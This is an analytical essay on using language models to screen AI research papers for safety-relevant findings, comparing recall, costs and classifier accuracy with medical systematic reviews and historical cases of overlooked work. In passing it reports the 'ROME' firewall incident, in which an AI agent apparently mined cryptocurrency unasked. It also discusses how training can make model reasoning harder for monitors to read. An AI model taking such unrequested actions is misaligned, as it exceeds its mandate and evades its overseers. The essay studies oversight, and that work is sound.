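The filter missed one trial because its abstract used "RCT" instead of a word beginning with "random". Recall differed by only one paper, so the main benefit was halving the number of records people had to read. At about $0.00051 per abstract, the model would have cost a little over $3 for the diabetes records and about $91 for the whole month.

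Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly simple task. Authors nearly always say when they have run a randomised trial, and the definition hardly changes from one review to the next. The test also relied on a keyword, so a diabetes trial that didn't match "diabetes" would have been left out. Tran and colleagues suggest using a keyword to set the topic and a model to do the rest. That would limit the number of papers, but it would also miss some of the papers that keyword searches miss.

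AI can screen every new AI paper on arXiv instead of searching for relevant ones. Screening the abstracts of all 19,618 computer science papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would cost about $10 at the price Tran and colleagues paid, or about $80 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Retrieval recall would then be 100% for those papers, regardless of their citation counts or wording. Results in blogs and company reports would still need to be collected separately.

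Paying people to read the false positives would cost more than the computing. Suppose 2% of the papers, about 392, are relevant. With a specificity of 85.9%, people would have to read about 2,700 irrelevant abstracts along with the relevant ones. With the 97.9% that otto-SR achieved in medicine, they would have to read about 400. Even at the lower specificity, 100 researchers sharing the work would each read about 30 abstracts per month.

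The same method is less practical for old papers. The arXiv index that Li and Zhao used has 3.16 million records. GPT-4o mini could screen them all for about $1,600, but at the same specificity it would select roughly 445,000 irrelevant papers. A stricter model would have to screen everything selected again before people could read the rest. For a question about past research, it usually makes more sense to start with an agent and screen the whole index only when missing a paper would have serious consequences.

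For new papers, reading the full text is affordable too. GPT-5 screened full orthopaedics papers for two to three cents each, and at that rate a month of computer science papers would cost about $400–600. A full-text screen would at least have covered page 15 of *Let It Flow*, which describes the firewall incident.

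## Whether screening works for safety-relevant results

Screening tools did best in medicine when the criteria were clear and the abstract contained the facts needed to apply them. Safety-relevant results in capabilities papers often meet neither condition. Several projects have sorted AI papers by relevance to safety, and a few have tested their accuracy, but none appears to have measured what share of the safety-relevant results in capabilities papers it finds. The high recall figures from medicine are therefore only a rough guide to the recall the same models would achieve on these results.

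### How safety differs from medicine

A medical review might include only randomised trials of one drug in adults with one disease. Each trial's abstract usually gives all these details, and the criteria stay the same throughout the review.

Whether a result is safety-relevant depends on what safety researchers already believe and what they work on. A finding about how a model words its reasoning could matter a lot to someone who monitors AI agents and hardly at all to someone who studies image classifiers.

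A paper's relevance to safety also changes with time, unlike whether it reports a randomised trial. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, review 683 papers on agents that update their own memory, tools or parameters from experience. They warn that harmless stored information can later influence decisions with more authority than it should have. Their survey covers techniques that developers adopted to make agents more capable, such as letting an agent build a library of reusable skills. Someone screening for safety in 2023 could reasonably have rejected a paper on skill libraries.

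Models from 2026 did much worse on software engineering reviews than in materials science, and unclear criteria are probably one reason. Whether a result should change what safety researchers do is also an unclear criterion.

One remedy is to replace that question with several specific ones, such as whether the system did something nobody had asked for, whether training made its reasoning harder to read, and whether a safeguard failed. A tool could answer each separately and select a paper if any answer is yes. The first question would cover the ROME incident even if nobody had thought to ask about cryptocurrency mining. However, false alarms add up. With five questions, each wrongly answered yes for 1% of irrelevant papers, the tool would select about 4.9% of those papers if the errors were independent. That is around 940 false alarms in a month of computer science papers.

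### What abstracts leave out

*Let It Flow* is an extreme case, because its abstract gives no hint of the firewall incident. Other capabilities papers reveal more.

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The abstract of the original paper mentions that a preliminary version, trained purely by reinforcement learning, produced output that mixed languages and was hard to read, and presents this as a defect that the company then addressed. The body explains that DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, and found that this slightly lowered its performance.

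That small loss is the important part for safety researchers who want to monitor models by reading their reasoning. It suggests that training a model only to get the right answer can make its reasoning harder for people to follow, and that developers have to give something up to keep it readable. A screener could pick out the paper from its abstract, but someone who read only the abstract would think the problem had been solved without any loss.

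Coconut, a method developed by researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, feeds a model's internal state back in as the next input instead of having the model write out each step of its reasoning in words. The abstract of the December 2024 paper explains this but doesn't discuss safety, although the change matters to anyone who relies on readable reasoning. A screener looking for safety papers would probably reject the paper, and reading the full text might not change the verdict. The screening criteria would need to mention readable reasoning.

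So full-text screening would help with the firewall incident and the cost of DeepSeek's language reward, while Coconut calls for better criteria. Three papers can't show how common each situation is. But suppose that a share *b* of relevant papers mention their finding only in the body, and that an abstract screener finds a share *r* of the others. Its total recall is then about

(1 − b) × r.

A tool that screens only abstracts, with 95% recall on the findings that appear there, would have only 60% recall overall if 37% of relevant papers mentioned their findings only in the body. Nobody has measured that share for AI papers.

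### Disagreement about what counts as safety

Even projects that look only for safety papers disagree widely about which ones qualify. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning, then compared the results with those from Roytburg and Miller's study of the gap between safety and ethics research. The table shows where the model put the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified.

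| Silva's category | Roytburg and Miller's 1,882 safety papers | Roytburg and Miller's 2,091 ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 4.7% |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 81.1% |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% | 4.5% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 9.6% |

The two projects' labels mostly agree on ethics but mostly disagree on safety. A tool that reproduced Silva's labels perfectly would have a recall of 27% when tested against Roytburg and Miller's.

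The main reason is that they used different definitions. Silva counted only work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control, because AI companies use that definition to decide which risks require action. Silva adopts it partly to criticise it, and points out that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Roytburg and Miller also counted robustness and explainability. But adding Silva's whole reliability category raises the match only to 58.3%. Silva explains that many of the remaining papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in conservative reinforcement learning, which discourages a system from trying untested behaviour.

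Other researchers would count some of those papers too. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) list eight types of safety risk, including unsafe exploration, the danger that a system causes harm while learning by trial and error. They argue that defining safety by the risk of human extinction excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt that risk resist safety measures. The largest group of papers in their review is about noise and outliers in data, which Silva's definition mostly leaves out.

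Yet even this broad review would have excluded most of the results at issue here. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened the abstracts of 2,783 papers, read the full texts of those that passed, and kept 383. They excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. That rule makes sense for a review of safety research, but it depends on a paper's stated motivation rather than its findings, so they would have rejected *Let It Flow* and the Coconut paper even after reading them carefully.

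Safety keywords are unreliable even for finding safety papers. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators read the titles and abstracts of 790 language-processing papers that had matched a list of alignment keywords, and judged that only 497 (63%) were about alignment.

### How ETO tested its classifier

ETO, which has the largest count of safety papers, has published the most complete accuracy test. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. They then wrote 83 simple rules for guessing relevance. Most looked for particular words, venues or dates, and the rest used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only the rules with at least 74% precision on a development set.

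The rules assigned rough labels to a larger collection, including 15,000 articles that nobody had read. ETO trained a conventional statistical classifier on these labels and tested it on held-out articles. The classifier had 79.8% recall and 73.1% precision on the articles with human labels.

The classifier missed about one safety paper in five. If the same rates applied to the 45,000 articles it selected for 2018–2023, about 33,000 of them would actually be about safety, and another 8,300 safety articles would be missing. The true total would be about 41,000, fairly close to ETO's count because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. The errors matter more for finding papers, since a researcher relying on the selection would not find the 8,300 missing articles.

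These rates may not apply to the whole collection. ETO took some of its labelled articles from conferences and workshops related to safety, so they probably included a larger share of safety papers and borderline cases than AI research does in general. Across all subjects, half the articles in ETO's collection also have no abstract, which leaves a classifier little to work with. The share is probably lower in AI.

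The human labels were uncertain too. A second person independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first on 75%. Two people labelling at random would agree on 50% if each marked half the articles relevant, and on 68% if each marked a fifth. Agreement of 75% is therefore modest, and some of the classifier's apparent mistakes were probably on articles that people would disagree about.

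A current language model would probably apply ETO's definition more accurately than this older classifier, but the definition is poorly suited to finding safety-relevant results in capabilities papers. It ordinarily excludes papers on making AI more accurate or efficient, and annotators using it must reject a paper if its relevance is unclear. Anyone looking for safety-relevant results would want to include unclear papers by default.

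### Databases built with language models

Newer projects use language models instead of hand-written rules, but most have been checked less thoroughly for missed papers. Some teams tested their method on papers that were easy to find. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword search on 75 known safety papers from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. The search found 68 of them, or 90.7%, which seems close to medical standards, but the choice of papers favoured the search.

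Roytburg and Miller then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, remove irrelevant papers. Two people checked 120 of its decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but 111 out of 120 is 92.5%, so the figure appears to be simple agreement. All 120 papers had already passed the keyword search, so the check could not detect relevant papers that the search had missed.

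Silva checked the main model's decisions with a second language model, Gemma 4. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers, with the sample weighted to match the whole collection. One of the paper's two authors judged the 30 cases in the sample where the models disagreed. In 18 of these, the main model had kept a paper it should have dropped, but it had never dropped one it should have kept. This is encouraging, but nobody examined the papers that both models dropped, and the models may have made the same mistakes.

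In some surveys, researchers check only the papers that the model keeps. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of harmful content and language models, used GPT-4 Turbo to screen 3,087 titles and abstracts, and the model discarded 2,336. Four of the researchers read the other 751 papers in full and kept 372, so the model's precision was about 50%. The researchers acknowledge that automated screening could introduce bias, and say they guarded against it by using generous criteria and reading every paper the model kept.

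Reading those papers removes false alarms but can't recover relevant studies from the 2,336 discards. If 0.4% of the discards were relevant, the survey missed about nine studies and the screening had 98% recall. If 5% were relevant, it missed about 117 and recall was only 76%. Reading 300 random discards and finding none relevant would have shown, with 95% confidence, that recall was at least about 94%. That would have taken five hours at a minute per abstract, plus extra time for borderline papers.

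matthewkenney, in *S2ORC Safety*, describes a database of 16,806 papers that does include a second look at some discards. A program grouped computer science papers by similarity, and GPT-5.4 mini screened whole groups before labelling individual papers. The model then reconsidered exclusions that looked suspicious. This probably recovered some safety papers, but a capabilities paper with one safety-relevant page would sit in a group of ordinary capabilities papers, and its exclusion would not look suspicious. The database's description warns that the labels are "not ground truth".

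Corm's database, which Claude helped to build, relies on citations instead. Readers soon noticed that it was missing two papers from a well-known interpretability series and everything from Distill, an online journal that published much of the early work in that field. They could spot these gaps because they knew the field's main publications, but nobody has a similar mental list of safety-relevant pages in capabilities papers.

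The MIT AI Risk Repository has an easier task than any of these because it collects risks that people have already identified in existing frameworks and classifications. It is useful for checking which dangers people have described and could help someone write screening criteria, but it doesn't test whether a tool can recognise a danger that a paper's authors barely mention.

The Guardrail comes closest to what a safety researcher needs, because it screens new papers continuously. Its developer acknowledges that the model makes mistakes in both directions but believes that it finds most relevant papers. The Guardrail reviewed 698 papers for one weekly issue and 1,215 for another. For the first, it selected EternalMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, on the grounds that mathematics is "a domain critical for safety". That may be true, but the same could be said of almost any important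 ability, so a screener that accepts such arguments will have high recall because it selects far too many papers.

The conference tracker described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers only papers with a safety focus. Its team wanted to score how much each paper matters for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe), but left this out because they found that language models judged it poorly and people sometimes disagreed. They give no figures, and stronger models than the ones they used may do better. But if people can't agree on the right answers, there is no good way to show that a model has improved. The team has published the classifier's reasoning for every paper, so others can at least check it for errors.

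### A month of papers at different levels of recall

arXiv received 19,618 computer science papers in September 2026. Suppose that 2% of them, about 392, contain a safety-relevant result, and that a screening tool correctly discards 98% of the rest.

| Recall | Relevant papers found | Relevant papers missed | False alarms | Papers to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 373 | 20 | 385 | 757 |
| 80% | 314 | 78 | 385 | 698 |
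| 60% | 235 | 157 | 385 | 620 |

The tool with 60% recall misses about eight times as many relevant papers as the one with 95%. At the same rate over a year, it would miss nearly 1,900 papers instead of about 235.

But a user could easily miss the difference. Both tools produce a list of several hundred papers, of which between 38% and 49% are relevant. The worse tool takes less time to use because its list is shorter. Satisfied readers and ten top results that look relevant are therefore poor evidence of high recall. To check recall, someone has to examine papers that the tool discarded.

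### A study that would measure recall

The most direct test would be to draw AI papers at random, have experts read them in full, and then see how many of the relevant ones each tool selects. The size of the study depends on how precise the answer needs to be. If a tool's true recall is *p*, the number of relevant papers needed to estimate it to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, is approximately

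n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

Measuring a recall of 90% to within five percentage points requires about 138 relevant papers (*n* = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). The experts don't know in advance which papers are relevant, so they would have to read about 13,800 papers to find that many at 1% prevalence, or 6,900 at 2%.

At 20 minutes each, reading 13,800 papers would take 4,600 hours, or two to three years of full-time work for one person. That is a lot for a small research group, but feasible for a large AI company or a government institute.

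A smaller study would still be useful. With 30 relevant papers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points for a tool with 90% recall and 18 points for one with 60%. The study would usually distinguish a good tool from a bad one, but it would be too imprecise to choose between two good tools. If 2% of papers are relevant, it would require about 1,500 papers and 500 hours.

Mistakes by the experts could distort estimates of recall more than a small sample would. Suppose that they recognise all 138 relevant papers among 13,800 but also mark 1% of the irrelevant ones as relevant. That adds about 137 false labels, so half of the papers labelled relevant are actually irrelevant. A tool that finds 90% of the truly relevant papers and rejects all the others would then appear to have a recall of about 45%.

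A second expert should therefore reread every paper that the first marks as relevant. In this example, that is 275 papers, or about 92 hours of reading. Relevant papers that the first expert misses are harder to correct for, since rereading everything would double the reading time. Rereading a random sample of the rejected papers would give a rough estimate of how many relevant ones the first expert missed.

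The experts also need a more specific question than whether a paper is relevant to safety. Each could name one area, such as monitoring agents or testing for dangerous abilities, and record which belief or decision the finding would change. Disagreements would then be easier to settle, and the study could report recall for each area. The experts should also note where in the paper the finding appears. This would give the first estimate of how many findings appear only in the body, and therefore how many more a full-text screen could find.

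The papers should be newer than the tested models' training data, so that memorisation doesn't inflate the scores. The researchers should also settle on their prompts before they see any labels, so that they don't inflate the scores by tuning the prompts to the test set.

### Cheaper designs and their biases

A team could avoid most of the reading by letting a tool screen the papers first. The experts would read everything it selected and a random sample of what it discarded. In the monthly example, a sample of 1,000 discarded papers should contain about one relevant paper if the tool's recall is 95%, and about eight if it is 60%.

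| True recall | Relevant papers among 1,000 discards | 95% confidence interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 78% to almost 100% |
| 60% | 8 | 44% to 78% |

The intervals are wide, but they barely touch, so the design could usually distinguish the two tools. It requires at most about 1,760 full texts, compared with 6,900 for the simple random sample at the same prevalence. It introduces no systematic bias as long as the experts read full texts and don't know the tool's verdicts. If they know the tool rejected a paper, they may look less carefully, so the two groups should be mixed.

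Using a stronger model to choose which discarded papers the experts read would narrow the intervals. The model could read the full text of every discarded paper and flag any that might be relevant. The experts would then read all of the flagged papers and a random sample of the rest. If they read one unflagged paper in 20, for example, each relevant one they found would count as 20, to represent the ones that nobody read. If the model were often wrong, the estimate would be less precise but still unbiased, because every discarded paper would have a known chance of being read.

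Treating the stronger model's labels as the correct answers would be cheaper still but much riskier. Both models might overlook the same papers, which would make the measured recall too high. Having experts label only abstracts has a similar problem. A screener that reads only abstracts could score 100% on such a test while missing every finding that appears only in the body of a paper.

Another easy test is to collect capabilities papers that safety researchers already know to be important and see how many the tool selects. A few people could assemble such a list within days. But papers that people have noticed probably have clearer abstracts or more famous authors than the ones they miss. Discussions of these papers may also be in the models' training data. A low score would therefore be strong evidence against a tool, but a high score would be much weaker evidence in its favor.

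Checking a screening tool against papers that people find independently has a milder form of the same bias. Suppose newsletters and colleagues turn up 60 relevant papers in a month and the tool selected 45 of them, which suggests a recall of 75%. If the tool found 300 relevant papers altogether, the estimated total is 300 / 0.75, or 400. This assumes the tool is as likely to find relevant papers that people missed as ones they noticed. Usually people and the tool both find the obvious papers, so the true total is probably more than 400 and the true recall below 75%.

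Researchers could also insert paragraphs about unexpected behaviour at different depths in ordinary papers and check whether a full-text screener flags them. This would need hardly any expert reading, because the researchers would already know the right answers, and it would show whether models overlook things late in long papers. But a planted paragraph may stand out from the text around it, and researchers can only plant behaviour they have thought of. The test would work best alongside the random sample of discards, which can turn up findings they didn't anticipate.

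## What missed findings cost

Hundreds of hours of expert reading are justified only if missed findings do real damage. Missed findings can do harm in four ways: researchers repeat finished work, a warning arrives too late, a review reaches the wrong conclusion, or two groups each hold part of an answer and nobody combines the parts. Medicine has much better evidence on these harms than AI, where most of the evidence is anecdotal.

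### Repeated work

Anyone planning a medical trial should know about earlier trials of the same treatment. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, Robinson and Goodman (2011) checked how many of these earlier trials researchers cite. They took 1,523 trials, dating from 1963 to 2004, from 227 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of similar trials) published in 2004, each covering at least four trials. For each trial, they counted how many others in its meta-analysis were published more than a year earlier, and how many of those its report cited.

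The median share of earlier trials cited was 21%. Measured by participants instead of trials, the median was 24%, so authors were not simply picking the largest trials. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five earlier trials to cite, 254 cited none and 257 cited only one. Some had as many as 58 to cite, according to Science News' *Citation amnesia*, but the median number cited was two regardless of how many were available.

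Researchers may know about trials they don't cite. Robinson and Goodman could not find out why authors left trials out. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) suggests that people who write meta-analyses may take a broader view of what is relevant than people who run trials. Some authors may have used the uncited trials when planning their study, and others may have cited a systematic review instead of the individual trials. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* covers 4,003 trials and reports that the share citing a review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% since 2020.

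Ignoring earlier trials is wasteful only if they had already settled the question. Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, tested this by adding trials to a meta-analysis one at a time, in date order, to see when the answer became clear. Their best-known example is streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug injected after a heart attack. Researchers ran 33 trials of it between 1959 and 1988. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients already showed a statistically significant benefit, with the odds of death about 26% lower (95% confidence interval 8% to 41%). The next 25 trials enrolled 34,542 more patients and hardly changed the estimate.

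*Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (Boesen and Gluud, 2024) disputes that the question was settled in 1973. Testing for significance after every trial raises the risk of a false positive. With ten equally spaced tests, a useless drug would pass at least one about 19% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test. Boesen and Gluud used a method that requires stronger evidence when few patients have taken part, and estimated that a firm answer needed about 8,600 patients. By this standard, the evidence became conclusive in 1985, after the two largest trials, GISSI and ISIS-2, had begun. They also argue against pooling the early trials at all, because some compared streptokinase with another drug and some may not have properly randomized patients.

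Boesen and Gluud work at the unit that developed their method and did not register an analysis plan in advance, so the exact date deserves some caution. More importantly, they report that the ISIS-2 team had reviewed the earlier trials in 1982 and again in 1985, and had concluded that no plausible bias could explain the benefit. The team ran their trial anyway, to confirm the result at a time when many doctors distrusted meta-analysis. It also tested aspirin, alone and with streptokinase. A better literature search would therefore not have prevented ISIS-2, which had more than 17,000 patients, about half of the 34,542 in the supposedly redundant trials.

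The more recent *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* examined 983 trials of standard heart-attack treatments in mainland China, in which the control group got a placebo or no treatment. It classed 775 of them (79%) as redundant because they started or kept recruiting more than a year after clinical guidelines had made the treatment routine. Few medical findings are more visible than those in guidelines, so ignorance seems an unlikely explanation for most of these trials.

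Trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in heart surgery, are a clearer example of waste. *Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) collected 50 reports containing more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses. In the one on aprotinin, the estimated effect on blood transfusions had settled by the twelfth trial, in June 1992, after about 2,500 patients. Ten years later, more than 8,000 patients had taken part in trials. Some of the later trials may still have helped detect rare harms.

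Repeating studies also has some value as a check. Clarke and colleagues point out that early trials tend to exaggerate a treatment's effect. They cite an analysis of 65 meta-analyses in which a median of four studies were needed to get within 10% of the final estimate, but nobody could tell beforehand which estimates would keep changing.

### Delayed warnings

Clarke and colleagues also mention a far more serious delay. For years, babies slept on their fronts, although studies had already linked this position to a higher risk of sudden infant death. Clarke and colleagues say that if researchers had taken proper account of the accumulating evidence, they would have recognised the danger at least a decade earlier, which could have prevented tens of thousands of deaths.

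These studies observed families and did not assign babies to sleeping positions at random, so any single study could have been misleading. But the warning was easy to act on, because parents could turn a baby over without spending money or waiting for a new drug or a change in the law. This is the clearest case here in which knowing the earlier results would have changed what people did.

Better reading of the literature would not have helped in every case. Over 23 years, researchers ran 16 trials of steroids for people with brain injuries, but even combined, the trials were too small to show whether the drugs helped or harmed. Researchers learned that steroids increased deaths only after someone funded a very large trial.

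AI has no known comparable case. The closest is the ROME incident, which went largely unnoticed for a little over two months. No public account describes another company's agent doing the same thing in that time, but a company that didn't know to check its firewall logs might have missed it.

### Wrong conclusions in reviews

Most doctors rely on reviews and textbooks instead of reading trials. Antman and colleagues (1992) compared 30 years of expert advice on heart attacks with what a cumulative meta-analysis would have shown at the time. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* quotes some of the results. Most experts began recommending clot-dissolving drugs, even for limited uses, only 13 years after the trials could have shown that they worked. For drugs that prevent clots, such as aspirin, the delay before most experts recommended routine use was ten years. Some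 also kept recommending treatments that did not prevent deaths or might cause them.

The 13-year figure depends on the same early threshold that Boesen and Gluud reject, so it may be too high. Other delays don't depend on that threshold. Most experts took six years after the first published meta-analysis to recommend the aspirin-type drugs. In 1987, the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still described the benefits of dissolving clots as unproven, five years after a systematic review had found that it saved lives.

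A reviewer can reach a wrong conclusion without missing a paper. For example, eight small trials of a treatment might each fall short of statistical significance, with the benefit becoming clear only when someone pools the results. A reviewer who read all eight but didn't pool them could decide that the treatment is unproven. A language model that summarises papers one at a time could make the same mistake, even with perfect recall.

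Missing studies can still change a review's conclusions, as they did in three of the Cochrane reviews that otto-SR redid. Reviews of AI safety seldom pool numbers from different studies as those reviews do, so a missed paper is more likely to leave a gap in the review than to reverse its conclusion. A gap is a less dramatic error, but it is harder to notice.

### Connections that nobody makes

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson found a possible treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. He found it by reading two sets of papers whose authors ignored each other's work. The 25 articles in one set showed that fish oil changes the blood in several ways, such as making it less viscous. The 34 articles in the other suggested that the same changes would help people with Raynaud's. Nobody had proposed in print that fish oil might help these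 patients.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe how a link from A to C can go unnoticed when one literature links A to B, another links B to C, and neither cites the other. Their software takes the titles of papers on A and on C, removes about 5,000 uninformative words, and lists the words that the two sets share. A person then searches the matching titles for an argument that connects them. The best known of their six later examples links magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections. More than a dozen research groups went on to report low magnesium in migraine patients or a benefit from supplements.

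A clinical trial of fish oil soon followed, and Swanson (1989) presented it as support for the method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The trial was small, with 32 patients taking either fish oil or olive oil capsules (*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, 1989). After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group rose from 31 to 47 minutes. Among patients whose Raynaud's did not come from another disease, five of 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack when the researchers tried to provoke one, compared with one of nine on olive oil. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

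So Swanson was right that nobody had published the connection, but the harm from missing it was probably modest. It is also unclear whether the doctors who ran the trial got the idea from Swanson. In their abstract, they explain the idea by the effect of fish oil on blood vessels, and they might have thought of it themselves.

Finding such links automatically is difficult because there are so many possible ones. In a 2004 test described in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, software ranked everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's syndrome by the number of shared links. Fish oil came 1,025th, and 1,512th under a more refined measure. Language models can now judge whether a proposed link makes sense, which that software could not, but the number of combinations is still a problem. One month of arXiv's computer science papers forms about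 192 million pairs, and screening them all at the price Tran and colleagues paid per abstract would cost about $200,000.

Screening papers one at a time can't find a connection of this kind, since neither paper is relevant by itself. In AI safety, such connections are most likely to lie between the work of groups that seldom collaborate, such as safety and ethics researchers.

### Papers recognised decades late

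Some papers get hardly any citations for decades and then become famous. Scientometricians call them sleeping beauties. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) looked for them among 22 million papers from more than a century of natural and social science.

Earlier researchers had chosen cut-offs for how long a paper must sleep and how suddenly it must wake. Ke and colleagues wanted a measure without them. Let cₜ be a paper's citations in year t after publication, and let tₘ be the year in which citations peak. Draw a straight line ℓₜ from the citations in year 0 to the peak. The paper's score is then

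B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to tₘ.

A paper whose citations climb steadily to the peak stays on the line and scores 0. One with no citations in years 0 to 3 and ten in year 4 falls short of the line by 2.5, 5 and 7.5 in years 1 to 3, and scores 15. The longer the sleep and the higher the peak, the larger B becomes. Some of the highest-scoring papers are well known:

| Paper | Published | Citations took off | B |
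|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Pearson on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

Ke and colleagues found no natural dividing line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. It looks very rare in studies with strict cut-offs. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) counted 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, of which only 52 averaged at least five citations a year over the next two. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance of a late awakening at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no early citations. These findings are compatible because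 the number of sleeping beauties depends on the cut-off. But all these studies can count only papers that somebody eventually noticed, because citation counts can't distinguish an important paper that is still unnoticed from a worthless one.

Late citation is also a poor measure of ignorance. Physicists argued about the Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen paper long before 1994, and statisticians used Pearson's method, now called principal component analysis, for decades without citing the original. Citations of the graphitic oxide recipe rose sharply soon after physicists isolated graphene, which gave people a new reason to make graphitic oxide, so reading the paper in 1970 would have done them little good.

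The most useful result for safety researchers is that about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. So a finding often becomes important later, when another field develops a use for it. Someone screening for safety-relevant results might need to recheck old papers whenever a new kind of AI system appears.

### Rediscovery in AI safety

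Adversarial examples are the best-documented case of AI researchers overlooking earlier work. The term comes from a paper Christian Szegedy and colleagues posted in late 2013, which showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject back to 2004, when researchers worked out how to fool simple spam filters, and says that deep learning researchers later rediscovered phenomena others had already studied. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) likewise says that deep learning researchers seemed unaware of the older work.

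Biggio and Goodfellow both had a personal stake in this history. Biggio had published an attack on neural networks earlier in 2013, and Goodfellow was a co-author of Szegedy's paper. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the two discoveries as concurrent and mentions a 2012 email about Szegedy's work. Both accounts can be right. The two 2013 papers used similar methods, in which the attacker follows the model's gradients to find the most damaging change. The spam papers showed something different, that visibly adding words to an email could get it past a filter. Few people would have concluded from this that changes nobody can see could make a network mistake one object for another.

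Knowing the older work would probably have saved deep learning researchers some effort. Security researchers had already classified attacks by whether they corrupt the training data or target a finished model, and had considered defences against both. None of these accounts shows that a deployed system was less safe because deep learning researchers learned of this work late.

In the other main case, MIT researcher Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that safety researchers working on interpretability had reinvented or renamed several existing ideas. Casper had often heard them advise junior colleagues to start projects without reading much of the literature. In a survey of interpretability by Casper and colleagues, only four of the 21 subsections on research consisted largely of work from the safety community.

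Casper's main example is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping their representations. One sign of it is a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Other researchers had studied mixed representations under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012, and a 2016 paper on word meanings had already used the word "superposition". Casper thought the new vocabulary had cut safety researchers off from useful methods for separating features, and reported being confused and held back by it.

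One commenter replied that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable in itself. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but saw no sign that it had been in this case. Another commenter objected to Casper's comparison of explaining a network to program synthesis, in which software writes programs automatically. This commenter wrote that researchers might well learn from that field, but that calling their work a reinvention of it was far too strong. A third rejected the claim that detecting deception is almost the same problem as detecting trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, because whether a model is deceiving someone depends on its reasoning and not just on a sudden change in behaviour. Others agreed with Casper and added examples from their own areas.

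The researchers whom Casper criticised had not claimed the idea as their own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that "feature superposition isn't a novel idea" and related it to earlier work in mathematics and neuroscience. Casper acknowledged that this paper covered earlier research much more thoroughly than its 2017 and 2020 predecessors. A May 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, credited examples from a 1989 paper and included a request for readers to point out other missed work.

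Entanglement and superposition are related but not the same. A representation is entangled if it mixes things one would like to keep apart. Superposition is a more specific explanation, that a network mixes features because it has too few neurons to give each its own. The 2016 paper is a closer match to superposition. It argued that the different meanings of a word lie on top of one another in its embedding, and it separated them with sparse coding. Safety researchers took up a similar approach for language models in about 2023. They might have got there sooner if they had started from the 2016 paper, but that is speculation, and today's language models did not exist in 2016.

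Casper's evidence is anecdotal because it comes from one expert's reading of selected papers, but later accounts describe the same split. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how a separate "mechanistic" community formed alongside the language-processing researchers who already worked on interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the older group accused the newcomers of rediscovering its methods, and that the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight.

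The split seems to have narrowed quickly. Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with Atticus Geiger. One of the commenters had said safety researchers were overlooking Geiger's work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, introduces methods from the older tradition and considers when they are good enough. In this case, the missed findings probably led to a few years of partly duplicated work and some confusing terminology.

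### Whether someone else will find it

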